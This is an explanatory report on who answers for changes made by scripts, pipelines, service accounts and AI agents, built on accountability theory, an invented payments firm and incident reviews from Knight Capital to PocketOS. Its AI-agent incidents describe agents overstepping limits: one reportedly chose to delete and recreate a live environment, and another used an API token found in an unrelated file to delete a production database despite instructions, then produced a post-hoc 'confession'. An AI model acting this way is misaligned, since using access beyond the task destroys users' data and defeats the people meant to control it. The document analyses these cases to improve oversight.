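# Accountability for automated operational actions that have no documented owner or authority limit

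## What an accountability gap is and how automation opens one

Software now makes many of the changes to the computer systems that banks, shops and hospitals run on. It installs new versions of programs, restarts servers, deletes files and issues logins, often at night and without anyone approving the particular change. An accountability gap opens when nobody can show that a person or team owned one of these changes, authorized it within a stated limit, or had a duty to check it. The organization can usually work out what happened but has much more trouble working out who should have stopped it.

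An operational action is any change to a running system, such as a deployment (putting a new version of a program into use), a restart, a deletion, a change of access rights, or a failover, which moves work from a broken machine to a spare. An automated actor is any software that can carry out such an action. The simplest is a script, a short program that someone sets to run on a schedule. A more complex one is a pipeline, which builds and tests a new version of a program when a programmer submits a change and, if the tests pass, copies it to the servers that customers use. Scripts and pipelines both log in to the systems they change through a service account, a login meant for software rather than a person. The service account also counts as an automated actor because its name is often the only one in the log.

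AI agents are the newest kind of automation. An agent is a language model with access to tools that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has typed in. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, list deleting databases among the things agents already do in live systems. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, start from a more ordinary case, in which a coding agent writes code for a task and submits it under its own name. A developer reads and approves the change, which later fails in live use. Farrag and Saber ask who was responsible for catching the fault and what record exists of whether anyone tried. These questions apply just as well to a ten-line script, because they don't depend on the agent being clever.

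### A payments firm and its cleanup script

Tarnbrook Payments, an invented firm, processes card payments for small shops. It has 240 automated actors, though nobody there has ever counted them. One is a script that runs at two o'clock every night and deletes storage volumes that no server has used for 30 days. A storage volume is a virtual disk that the firm rents from a cloud provider, and the firm keeps paying for it after the server that used it is gone.

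An engineer wrote the script in 2022 because her manager wanted a smaller storage bill. She ran it under her own login for the first few weeks. Then the platform team, which maintains the firm's shared systems, moved it to a scheduler and made a service account for it by copying her permissions. Because she was a senior engineer, the service account could delete any volume in the firm. She and her manager both left in 2024.

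In 2025 the disputes team, which keeps evidence for shops whose customers contest a charge, set up its own automation. To save money, the automation disconnects the evidence archive from its server between quarterly reviews. After 30 days the archive met the cleanup script's test for an unused volume, and the script deleted all eleven of its disks, which held the only copy of the evidence.

Nothing had malfunctioned. The script followed its rule, the service account had permission, the disputes team had disconnected its own disks, and the log accurately recorded the deletion under the service account's name.

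### What it means to be accountable

Used loosely, the word "accountability" is little more than a compliment, and the political scientist Mark Bovens thought this sense had become a dustbin for good intentions. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines the word more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament or an audit office. At Tarnbrook, it might be the head of engineering on the morning after the deletion, or the internal auditors some months later.

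Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. He avoids the word "sanctions" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish. But without possible consequences, he argues, an actor who gives an account is only passing on information.

This definition leaves out transparency and control, which firms often offer as accountability. Tarnbrook could make every deletion visible to all its staff in a log and still hold nobody to account, because no particular person has to explain an entry or ask about one. Control, for Bovens, means having power over conduct, and it includes orders and rules that work in advance, such as a permission system that refuses a deletion. Accountability comes after the fact, although people who expect questions later tend to act differently beforehand.

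Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. An automated actor does not fit this definition, because a script cannot justify its actions or face consequences. An AI agent can produce an explanation on request, but someone else still bears the consequences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) recalls a comparison by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, one of its co-authors, between blaming a computer and blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the harm but has no intent. Some person or team must therefore answer to the forum for each of the 240 automated actors, and the practical problem is identifying that person or team.

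People tend to blame whoever caused the harm. On the usual test, an act is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that this test settles little in an organisation, because it links the outcome to the acts of many people. At Tarnbrook, the engineer meets the test, as do the manager who wanted a smaller bill, the colleague who copied the permissions, and the disputes team that lost its own archive. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, distinguishes contributing to an outcome from having to answer for it, and argues that who has to answer should depend on who contributed. This may not happen in a firm that has not said who answers for what.

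Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. A party can be liable even if it did nothing wrong, sometimes because it has the money to pay.

Authority is the right to carry out or allow an action, and engineers easily confuse it with technical permission. The service account had permission to delete the evidence archive, meaning the cloud provider's software would accept the command, but nobody at Tarnbrook had ever decided that the account should be allowed to do so. The firm lacked an authority boundary, which is a stated limit on what an automated actor may do, to which systems, under which conditions and until when.

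An owner is the person, role or team that the firm has on record as answerable for an automated actor, with the power to change or stop it. The cleanup script was Tarnbrook's property from the day the engineer wrote it, but it had no owner in this sense after 2024.

### The links behind one action

Suppose the engineer had deleted eleven volumes by hand. To establish who was accountable, an outsider would need to know who wanted the deletion, who had the right to authorize it and did, who or what carried it out, and who had to check it. The outsider would also need a record linking these facts. The comparison below covers the manual deletion and the automated one.

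| Link | Deletion by hand | Deletion by the script |
|---|---|---|
| Someone wanted it | A manager asks for it that day | A manager wanted a smaller bill in 2022 |
| Someone granted authority | The manager approves this list of volumes | A colleague copied a login's permissions |
| Something acted | The engineer, under her own name | A service account |
| Someone had to check | A second engineer reads the list first | Nobody |
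| A record joins these | A ticket with the request, the approval and the list | A log line with a time, a volume number and an account name |

Farrag and Saber use a similar scheme. They reviewed 121 archived documents on AI coding tools, including vendors' terms that make the user responsible for checking what the tool produces. They found no artifact in those documents to show that the user had done the checking. Approvals do leave a record, but it shows only that someone with authority approved, not what that person understood. Farrag and Saber add that this was true long before AI agents existed, so the right-hand column of the table is a worse case of an old problem. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, name the point at which approvers keep their authority but can no longer understand what they approve.

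Automation damages the chain in several ways, most generally by moving the human decision earlier. The designers of an automated system decide in advance how it will treat cases they have not seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that they rarely see the results, which may reach people years later. In 2022 it was reasonable to treat a disk that no server had used for 30 days as rubbish, because nobody at Tarnbrook then disconnected a disk they meant to keep. By 2025 that was no longer true, but nobody made any decision about the script that year, so it is hard to find a bad one.

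The failure in the grant of authority is harder to notice. The engineer had broad permissions because the firm trusted her to look before she deleted anything. In practice, her judgement limited how she used them, but the service account received the permissions without that judgement. Leaving the script on her own login would have been no better, because the log would have recorded its actions under her name even when she was asleep and, after 2024, when she no longer worked there.

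Harm can also come from a combination of reasonable actions. Disconnecting an idle archive and deleting abandoned disks are both sensible housekeeping, but together they caused harm, and neither team had any reason to review the other's work. A change by one group can even trigger old code that everyone else has forgotten, as happened at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

Accountability gaps also open when staff leave. Bovens, writing about committees and government departments, described how people bring in rules and move on before anyone can see that the rules worked badly, so that an organisation's conduct becomes a mixture of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In a department, an official has to keep applying an orphaned decision and may one day question it. A scheduled script will keep doing what a departed manager wanted every night, without anyone's involvement,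 until somebody turns it off or the login expires.

### Many hands, learning machines and the nearest person

Philosophers and social scientists have studied accountability gaps for decades, mostly with larger disasters in mind. Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it becomes difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Nissenbaum (1996) applied it to computing as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were that people treat bugs as acts of nature, that they use the computer as a scapegoat, and that the software industry owns its products while disclaiming liability for them.

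Cooper and colleagues describe the several levels at which she found the problem of many hands. No single person in a software company is responsible for every development decision, and separate groups write separate parts of the software. One system depends on others that may be unreliable. When hardware is involved, it can be hard to tell a fault in the machine from a fault in the code. Tarnbrook's loss is mainly a case of systems that depend on each other.

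The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. The two researchers who analysed the case found it hard to blame one person, because any single failing might not have been fatal without the others.

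Thompson spends much of his 2017 paper arguing against the conclusion that nobody is responsible in such cases. The excuse that someone else would have done it fails because every member of the organisation could use it, which would lead to the absurd conclusion that no one did anything. Ignorance is a better excuse, but only if it is not negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen it, provided that mistakes of that kind were likely and a competent person would have known it.

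His most useful advice here is about how to describe what went wrong. There may be no answer to who caused the environmental harm of an oil spill, but there may well be one to who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, asking who lost the evidence archive at Tarnbrook is hopeless, but someone gave a cleanup script the right to delete every disk in the firm, and it is possible to find out who and probably when.

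The responsibility gap is a different idea from the accountability gap, despite the similar name. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. A machine that learns while it works upsets this division because its rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. Matthias argues that, for a growing class of such machines, nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

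Very little of Matthias's argument applies to the cleanup script, which does not learn. Anyone who read its ten lines in 2025 and knew what the disputes team was doing could have predicted which disks it would delete and on which night. Someone could have had control of the script, but the firm never decided who. That failure is much more ordinary than the one Matthias describes, and it has more ordinary remedies. His argument is stronger for AI agents, whose steps are harder to predict, but it is still open to dispute. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily lead to a responsibility gap. Even if an agent is unpredictable, a person chose which systems it could reach.

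Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a firm cannot say who had control, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what the machine did. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technical system's reputation at the operator's expense.

Elish's main case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident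 mainly on human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but plant managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, and designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information. The managers and designers received much less of the blame. She makes a similar argument about the pilots of Air France Flight 447, a highly automated aircraft that crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

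At Tarnbrook, the obvious candidate is the platform engineer on call that night. His team owns the scheduler, and at 2:05 a.m. he received a message that the cleanup had deleted eleven volumes. He had received a similar message every night for a year. He had not chosen the 30-day rule, he could not tell from the volume numbers which ones held evidence, and the volumes were already gone when the message arrived.

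If a firm rushed to name owners for 240 automated actions over a weekend, without asking whether each person could change or stop the action assigned to them, it might end up with 240 "crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little control over.

### Is the firm not liable anyway?

A lawyer could object that there is no accountability gap here, because Tarnbrook has a contract with the shops, lost their evidence, and must pay them. Which script caused the loss, and who wrote it, would be an internal matter for the firm.

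There are good reasons to hold the organisation responsible. Bovens observes that courts and administrative bodies often go straight to the organisation because this spares them from working out which official did what. Thompson accepts that some organisational responsibility is necessary, and reports its defenders' claims that it avoids blaming individuals unfairly and targets the party best able to pay compensation and carry out reforms.

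Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because then either all its members are to blame or none are, whatever each of them did. He also argues that an organisation reforms itself only when particular people change particular things, and they need to know what to change. His evidence is the 9/11 Commission, which deliberately declined to assign individual blame. Its report uses the phrase "information was not shared" when discussing failures of management. Thompson complains that anyone who hoped to redesign the jobs in question could not learn from the report who had failed to share it.

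Liability leaves Tarnbrook in the same position. Even if the firm compensates every shop in full, the script will run again at two o'clock the next morning with the same permissions. The firm's liability does not identify who inside it could have narrowed those permissions in 2022, or who can narrow them now.

Thompson proposes designating specific people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and correct its defects or recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone knows whom to hold to account, even when the eventual disaster is the work of many hands. He admits the irony that this creates still more hands. He also wants the overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but concedes that these requirements conflict, since people learn about an organisation largely by working inside it. At Tarnbrook, the people who best understand the cleanup script are probably on the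 platform team, which has its own reasons to think the script is fine.

Even a good overseer will not close the accountability gap completely. Thompson argues that the harm in a large failure exceeds the sum of the individual faults, so there will be some harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Naming an owner for the cleanup script would not have changed that, but it would have given the disputes team someone to ask before disconnecting its disks.

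## Four failures and what was missing in each

The faults in Tarnbrook's cleanup script are clearer than those in real failures, which the public often learns about from people with something to defend. After any real failure, an investigator needs to know who owned the automation, what limit the firm had stated, who had to check, and what the record showed. The answers differ considerably across four incidents between 2012 and 2026, and one of them, an outage at Amazon in 2025, may not have involved an accountability gap at all.

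### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker in Jersey City, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it made unintended trades for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million on them. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

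The trades came from a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router had a function called Power Peg, which sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order had been filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. This did no harm while the function was unused, but if it was started again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

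In the summer of 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The new code was meant to replace an old function, Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. As a result, the flag marked orders for the new programme on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

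When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and triggered Power Peg, which ran without its counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

The team responsible for the router had no written procedure for installing new code, although other groups at Knight did, and nobody required a second technician to review the work. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have found the missed server and prevented the incident.

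Knight's systems had also produced a warning that morning. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and no procedure required anyone to monitor them. Emailing a group is a weak check in any case, because each recipient can assume that a colleague is dealing with the problem.

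Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, which held positions that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. But no software checked the account against that limit and stopped the router, although one of Knight's trading groups did have an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff watched the account fill up on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from.

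Knight had given its technologists no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the router stayed connected to the market and kept trading while they looked for the fault. At one point they reasonably guessed that the newest change was to blame and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers still held Power Peg, however, and began running it too.

The rule on brokers' market access that Knight broke required its chief executive to certify every year that the firm's risk controls complied. In March 2012 he signed a certificate, and eight senior employees signed supporting ones. The SEC found his certificate defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he had not noticed. More seriously, in the reviews behind it, compliance staff mostly listed the controls Knight had and confirmed that they worked, a method that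 cannot reveal missing controls. After one of its desks traded on leftover test data in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that fault without asking broadly whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of its trading loss, accepted a censure, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

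The order names nobody at Knight. That is fair to the technician, since the firm had relied on one person to update eight servers without a mistake. But Thompson's complaint about the 9/11 report applies here too. A reader cannot learn who chose to leave Power Peg on the servers in 2003, or which team was responsible for it over the next nine years. Quite possibly no team was. Knight had withdrawn Power Peg, so nobody had authorized it to trade in 2012, and nobody had a duty to check that it had been removed.

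### DynamoDB, October 2025

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and many other AWS services depend on it. Late on 19 October 2025, programs that used AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia could no longer find DynamoDB, and the disruption that followed lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to a fault in the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the DNS, the directory that turns names into machines' numerical addresses.

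DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these entries. They change whenever machines fail or AWS adds capacity, so nobody could sensibly approve each change. AWS divides the work between two programs. The Planner draws up plans that each list the machines that should receive traffic. The Enactor takes the latest plan and applies it to DynamoDB's various names in turn. Three copies of the Enactor run independently, so the work continues if one fails.

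On 19 October, two of the copies interfered with each other. Programmers call this a race because the result depends on which process acts first.

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan already in force, and started applying it. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner carried on and produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
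4. The second Enactor then began its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. Around the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start, and that result was now out of date.
6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which had just come into use. Every numerical address for DynamoDB in the region vanished.

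The deletion also left every Enactor unable to apply another plan, so the automation could not repair the damage. Engineers traced the problem to DNS within fifty minutes and had restored the entries by 2:25 a.m.

AWS's clean-up and Tarnbrook's script each deleted something because it was old, without checking whether anything still depended on it. Outsiders can't be certain whether AWS also had Tarnbrook's accountability gap, because the summary does not identify the team that owned the automation or the people who reviewed its design.

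Still, AWS had people with the power to change or stop the automation. They repaired the entries by hand, and AWS then switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. Later that morning, another automated system, which moves traffic away from machines that fail a health check, began taking healthy machines out of service. Engineers switched that off too, and turned it back on four and a half hours later. Nobody at Knight had clear instructions for changing or stopping its automation.

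The grant of authority looks sound too. AWS built the Enactors to change DNS entries. It had also foreseen that an old plan might replace a newer one, because it had added a check to prevent that, but the check ran too early. Someone at AWS can presumably explain why the check ran only once and why the clean-up did not first test whether a plan was in use, whereas Tarnbrook has nobody who can answer such questions.

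A competent owner with a clear limit and a reviewer can still be wrong. The DynamoDB outage is probably an example, although AWS wrote the only detailed account and chose what to include. Even if a reviewer should have caught the race condition, that doesn't show an accountability gap. If every fault a reviewer misses counted as one, the term would mean the same thing as "failure."

AWS does admit that it had "no established operational recovery procedure" for one situation, in which the system that manages its physical servers collapsed under its backlog after DynamoDB came back. Engineers tried several remedies before they held back new work and restarted selected machines, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had caught up. This is closer to what happened at Knight, but the AWS engineers had the authority to slow the system down while they worked on it.

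### Cost Explorer and the Kiro agent, December 2025

Two months later, AWS had a much smaller outage that caused far more dispute. It affected Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had caused the outage. TechTarget dates that report to 19 February 2026, and Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

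Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro make some changes and the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the change, though Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* notes that this is normally required. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper that there had been two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable".

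Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It said the event was extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder reports that Amazon had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) presents both accounts without choosing between them.

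The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because in both, an engineer's permissions allowed more than they should have and no one noticed before the outage. Amazon's phrase "broader than expected" implies that somebody expected narrower permissions. Either nobody had written that expectation down, or nobody had compared it with the engineer's actual role. In its reply, Amazon did not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment, and it called the interruption "brief" without giving its length.

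Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage by hand, but a person might well have hesitated before deleting a live environment. AWS, like Tarnbrook, had given an automated system the permissions without any check to take the place of that hesitation.

"User error" also leaves unclear which user was at fault. It could mean the engineer who ran Kiro or whoever configured the role, and these may be different people on different teams. If Kiro was running with its default settings, somebody approved the deletion; otherwise, somebody had turned off the request for approval. Without knowing which, readers will tend to picture the engineer at the keyboard, the person Elish would expect to take the blame.

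After the outage, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. This supports the Financial Times's account of the missing second approval, because Amazon would not need to introduce a requirement it already enforced. The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not specified who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers access by an agent. A second reviewer may not help much if reviewers don't read closely. An Amazon engineer quoted in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) said that people rely on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

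A similar dispute followed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's website and app. Citing CNBC and the Financial Times, Nolan writes that internal documents both outlets had seen originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the staff meeting about the outages. Amazon maintained that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that even that one was caused by a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far. The deletion may have been justified, since first drafts are often wrong. But an auditor who saw only the final version a year later would not know that anyone had suspected the AI tools.

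### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder published a long and angry post the next day, before he had the data back.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. It found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. This required an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another company's systems, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove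 web domains, but Railway's systems accepted it for any command, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single command that deleted the live database within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups.

On Saturday morning, staff at rental offices had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

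PocketOS's agent had instructions never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. But the rule, as the agent later quoted it, covered commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command. Crane also believed the token's permissions were limited, but they were not. Railway's systems enforced neither limit. They checked that the token was valid and then carried out the request. Crane concluded that instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing".

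Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. He confirms the outline of Crane's story but gives a different account of the token and the backups.

Crane had written that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging. PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it clear which type to choose. Both are partly right. A token for staging alone should have protected the live database. But the workspace and project tokens restrict where a command can act, not what it can do, and Crane needed a token that could only edit domains. Railway offered finer permissions only through a method intended for outside apps. If the domains belonged to the live service, as seems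 likely, a project token might have allowed the same deletion.

Crane was wrong about the backups, though he had reason to worry because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the backups only looked unavailable on the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane had connected. Crane agreed about the 30 minutes. But his original post said he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion and still had no answer on recovery more than 30 hours later. Railway's post does not explain the delay.

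Railway's most damaging admission concerns the deletion command. A customer who deleted a volume on the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, and Abdelwahab had promoted this option in an earlier post as protection against accidental deletions. When a program requested the same deletion, it took effect at once. Someone at Railway had evidently decided that people need time to change their minds, but the older route that software used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. Tom's Hardware wrote that the company "appears to admit some culpability".

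PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and Railway more than the agent. When someone complained that he was blaming everything except PocketOS, he admitted one mistake, keeping a production key on a company computer. He compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver had paid for but that did not exist. Cooper's statement, which Leib quotes, attributed the incident both to a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token and to an old endpoint that lacked the delay. By that account, PocketOS was responsible for the agent and the token, and Railway for the old code. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry lists PocketOS and Crane as deployers of the system, and Cursor, its maker Anysphere and Anthropic as developers.

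The agent's explanation for deleting the volume is poor evidence of why it acted. When Crane asked for a reason, the agent listed the rules it had broken and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this as a confession, but the agent wrote it after the deletion, for a user who plainly wanted an explanation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation, and that they can be sycophantic. The command that reached Railway is more reliable evidence but contains much less information. It carried a valid token and a volume number, and Railway's systems treated it like a command from any pipeline.

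The agent at PocketOS did have an owner, at least in practice, because Crane's firm chose it, ran it and could have stopped it. The firm lacked an enforced limit on the token, and nobody checked the agent's guess before the deletion.

Nolan describes a simpler case, in which an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, let Anthropic's tool Claude Code carry out changes to a website from start to finish, and it erased the live system along with years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS, and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion. Grigorev had set the task and removed the checks himself, so it was clear who should answer for the deletion. At PocketOS, several companies had made the decisions that led to the deletion, and each could point to a safeguard that another should have provided.

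### The answers side by side

The answers for Knight come from a regulator's investigation. The answers for the other three incidents come mostly from what the people and companies involved chose to make public, or from what employees told reporters.

| | Knight Capital | DynamoDB | Cost Explorer | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned the automation? | No known owner for Power Peg after 2003 | Team not named, but AWS staff could repair it and switch it off | Unclear; Amazon blames an unnamed user's error | PocketOS, which ran the agent and created the token |
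| What limit was stated? | $2 million on one account, with no automatic stop | A plan had to be newer than the last one, but the check ran only once | Permissions narrower than the engineer really had | Written instructions to the agent, which Railway's systems could not enforce |
| Who had to check? | Nobody, when the new code went in | Not public | No second person, according to the Financial Times | Nobody, before the deletion |
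| What did the record show? | 97 emails that nobody acted on | The order of events, as AWS reconstructed it | Two conflicting accounts | A valid token and a volume number |
| Was there an accountability gap? | Yes | Probably not | Probably, over the permissions | In part: an owner, but no enforced limit and no check |

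## Listing the automated actors and naming an owner for each

A firm that wants an owner for every automated actor has to list them first, because old automation is easy to forget. At Knight Capital, someone would have had to remember that Power Peg was still on the servers before anyone could name an owner for it.

Tarnbrook Payments, which lost its evidence archive, already has a partial list of its automated actors. Since 2023 it has asked its teams to enter their automation in a shared catalogue, with a name beside each entry, and they have entered 180 actors. Because the catalogue holds only what people thought to enter, the firm builds a second list from the systems that run the automation and compares the two.

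| Kind of actor | Where the firm finds it | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | Settings of the tool that builds and deploys software | Deployments that someone runs from a laptop |
| Scheduled jobs | Schedulers on servers and in the cloud account | Timers inside an application |
| Service accounts | The login directory and the cloud provider's list of accounts | Accounts that exist only inside an application |
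| Infrastructure controllers, which keep adjusting machines or settings without a new request, as AWS's Planner and Enactors did | Configuration of the platforms they manage | Controllers that a supplier runs |
| AI agents | Agent platforms and the access tokens they use | Agents that work under a person's login |

The omissions in the last column can be large. Orchid Security's *The Identity Gap* (2026) reports that 67% of the non-human accounts the vendor analysed were inside applications and not visible to central identity tools. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) describes a survey in which 43% of organizations ran AI agents on shared or generic service accounts, and 31% said their agents sometimes worked under a person's identity. Such agents do not show up as agents in a list of accounts.

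Tarnbrook can catch some of them by checking the log of changes. If a login changed a live system last month and appears on neither list, the firm has found another actor. But a 90-day log can miss a quarterly job by a day or two.

Tarnbrook also has to avoid counting the same actor twice. The scheduler shows the cleanup script and the cloud provider shows its service account, but Tarnbrook counts them as one actor. When five scripts share an account, it lists all five, because someone may need to stop one without stopping the others.

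The second list has 240 actors, 60 of which teams never registered. Tarnbrook then checks the 180 names in the catalogue against its staff records. Twenty-seven belong to people who have left, including the engineer who wrote the cleanup script. The remaining 153 actors have a current owner, which is 64% of the 240. Checking only the catalogued actors against staff records would have given 85%, and checking only that the owner field was filled in would have given 100%. This is why internal auditors test whether a list is complete.

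Checking names against staff records usually means joining several systems. *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (2026), a set of test questions for AI security agents, includes the typical case of finding AWS credentials whose user cannot be traced through the login directory Okta to an active employee in the personnel system HiBob.

A one-off list soon goes out of date. *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026) followed one organization's Azure cloud account for about a year. At the start, about 11,000 non-human identities held permissions. Roughly 20,000 more appeared during the year, including some old ones that had come back into use. A list made on the first day would have missed nearly two-thirds of the identities eventually observed. In *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, more than 16%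 of organizations said they did not track the creation of AI-related identities at all. Tarnbrook's comparison is useful only if the firm automates it and runs it every week or so.

### How common are unowned accounts?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains why service accounts often lack an owner. When an employee joins, changes jobs or leaves, a standard process grants or withdraws their access. Service accounts are created outside that process, often during a project, and nobody reviews them afterwards. The book recommends reviewing their access on the same cycle as employees' access.

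Nobody has a good figure for how many accounts this affects. Most published figures come from companies that sell tools for managing accounts, and those figures measure different things.

The most widely repeated figure is 40%. BetaNews' *Why non-human identities are a security priority* (2025) reported that "40 percent of cloud NHIs" (non-human identities) "do not have an owner". The number comes from the security vendor Silverfort, whose *Insecurity in the shadows* (2025) also states it as fact in large type. In the body text, however, the claim is that more than half of customers *estimate* that 40% of these identities have an unknown owner. The note on methods describes account data from hundreds of customers and a 2023 survey, but doesn't explain which of them, if either, produced the estimate.

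Orchid Security also arrived at 40%, using a different method. According to Security Boulevard's *Bulk of Identities Are Unseen and Unmanaged in the Enterprise* (2026), its analysis counted an account as orphaned if the account's creator had left the organization. That count includes accounts that a colleague has since taken over and misses those whose creators still work there but have forgotten them.

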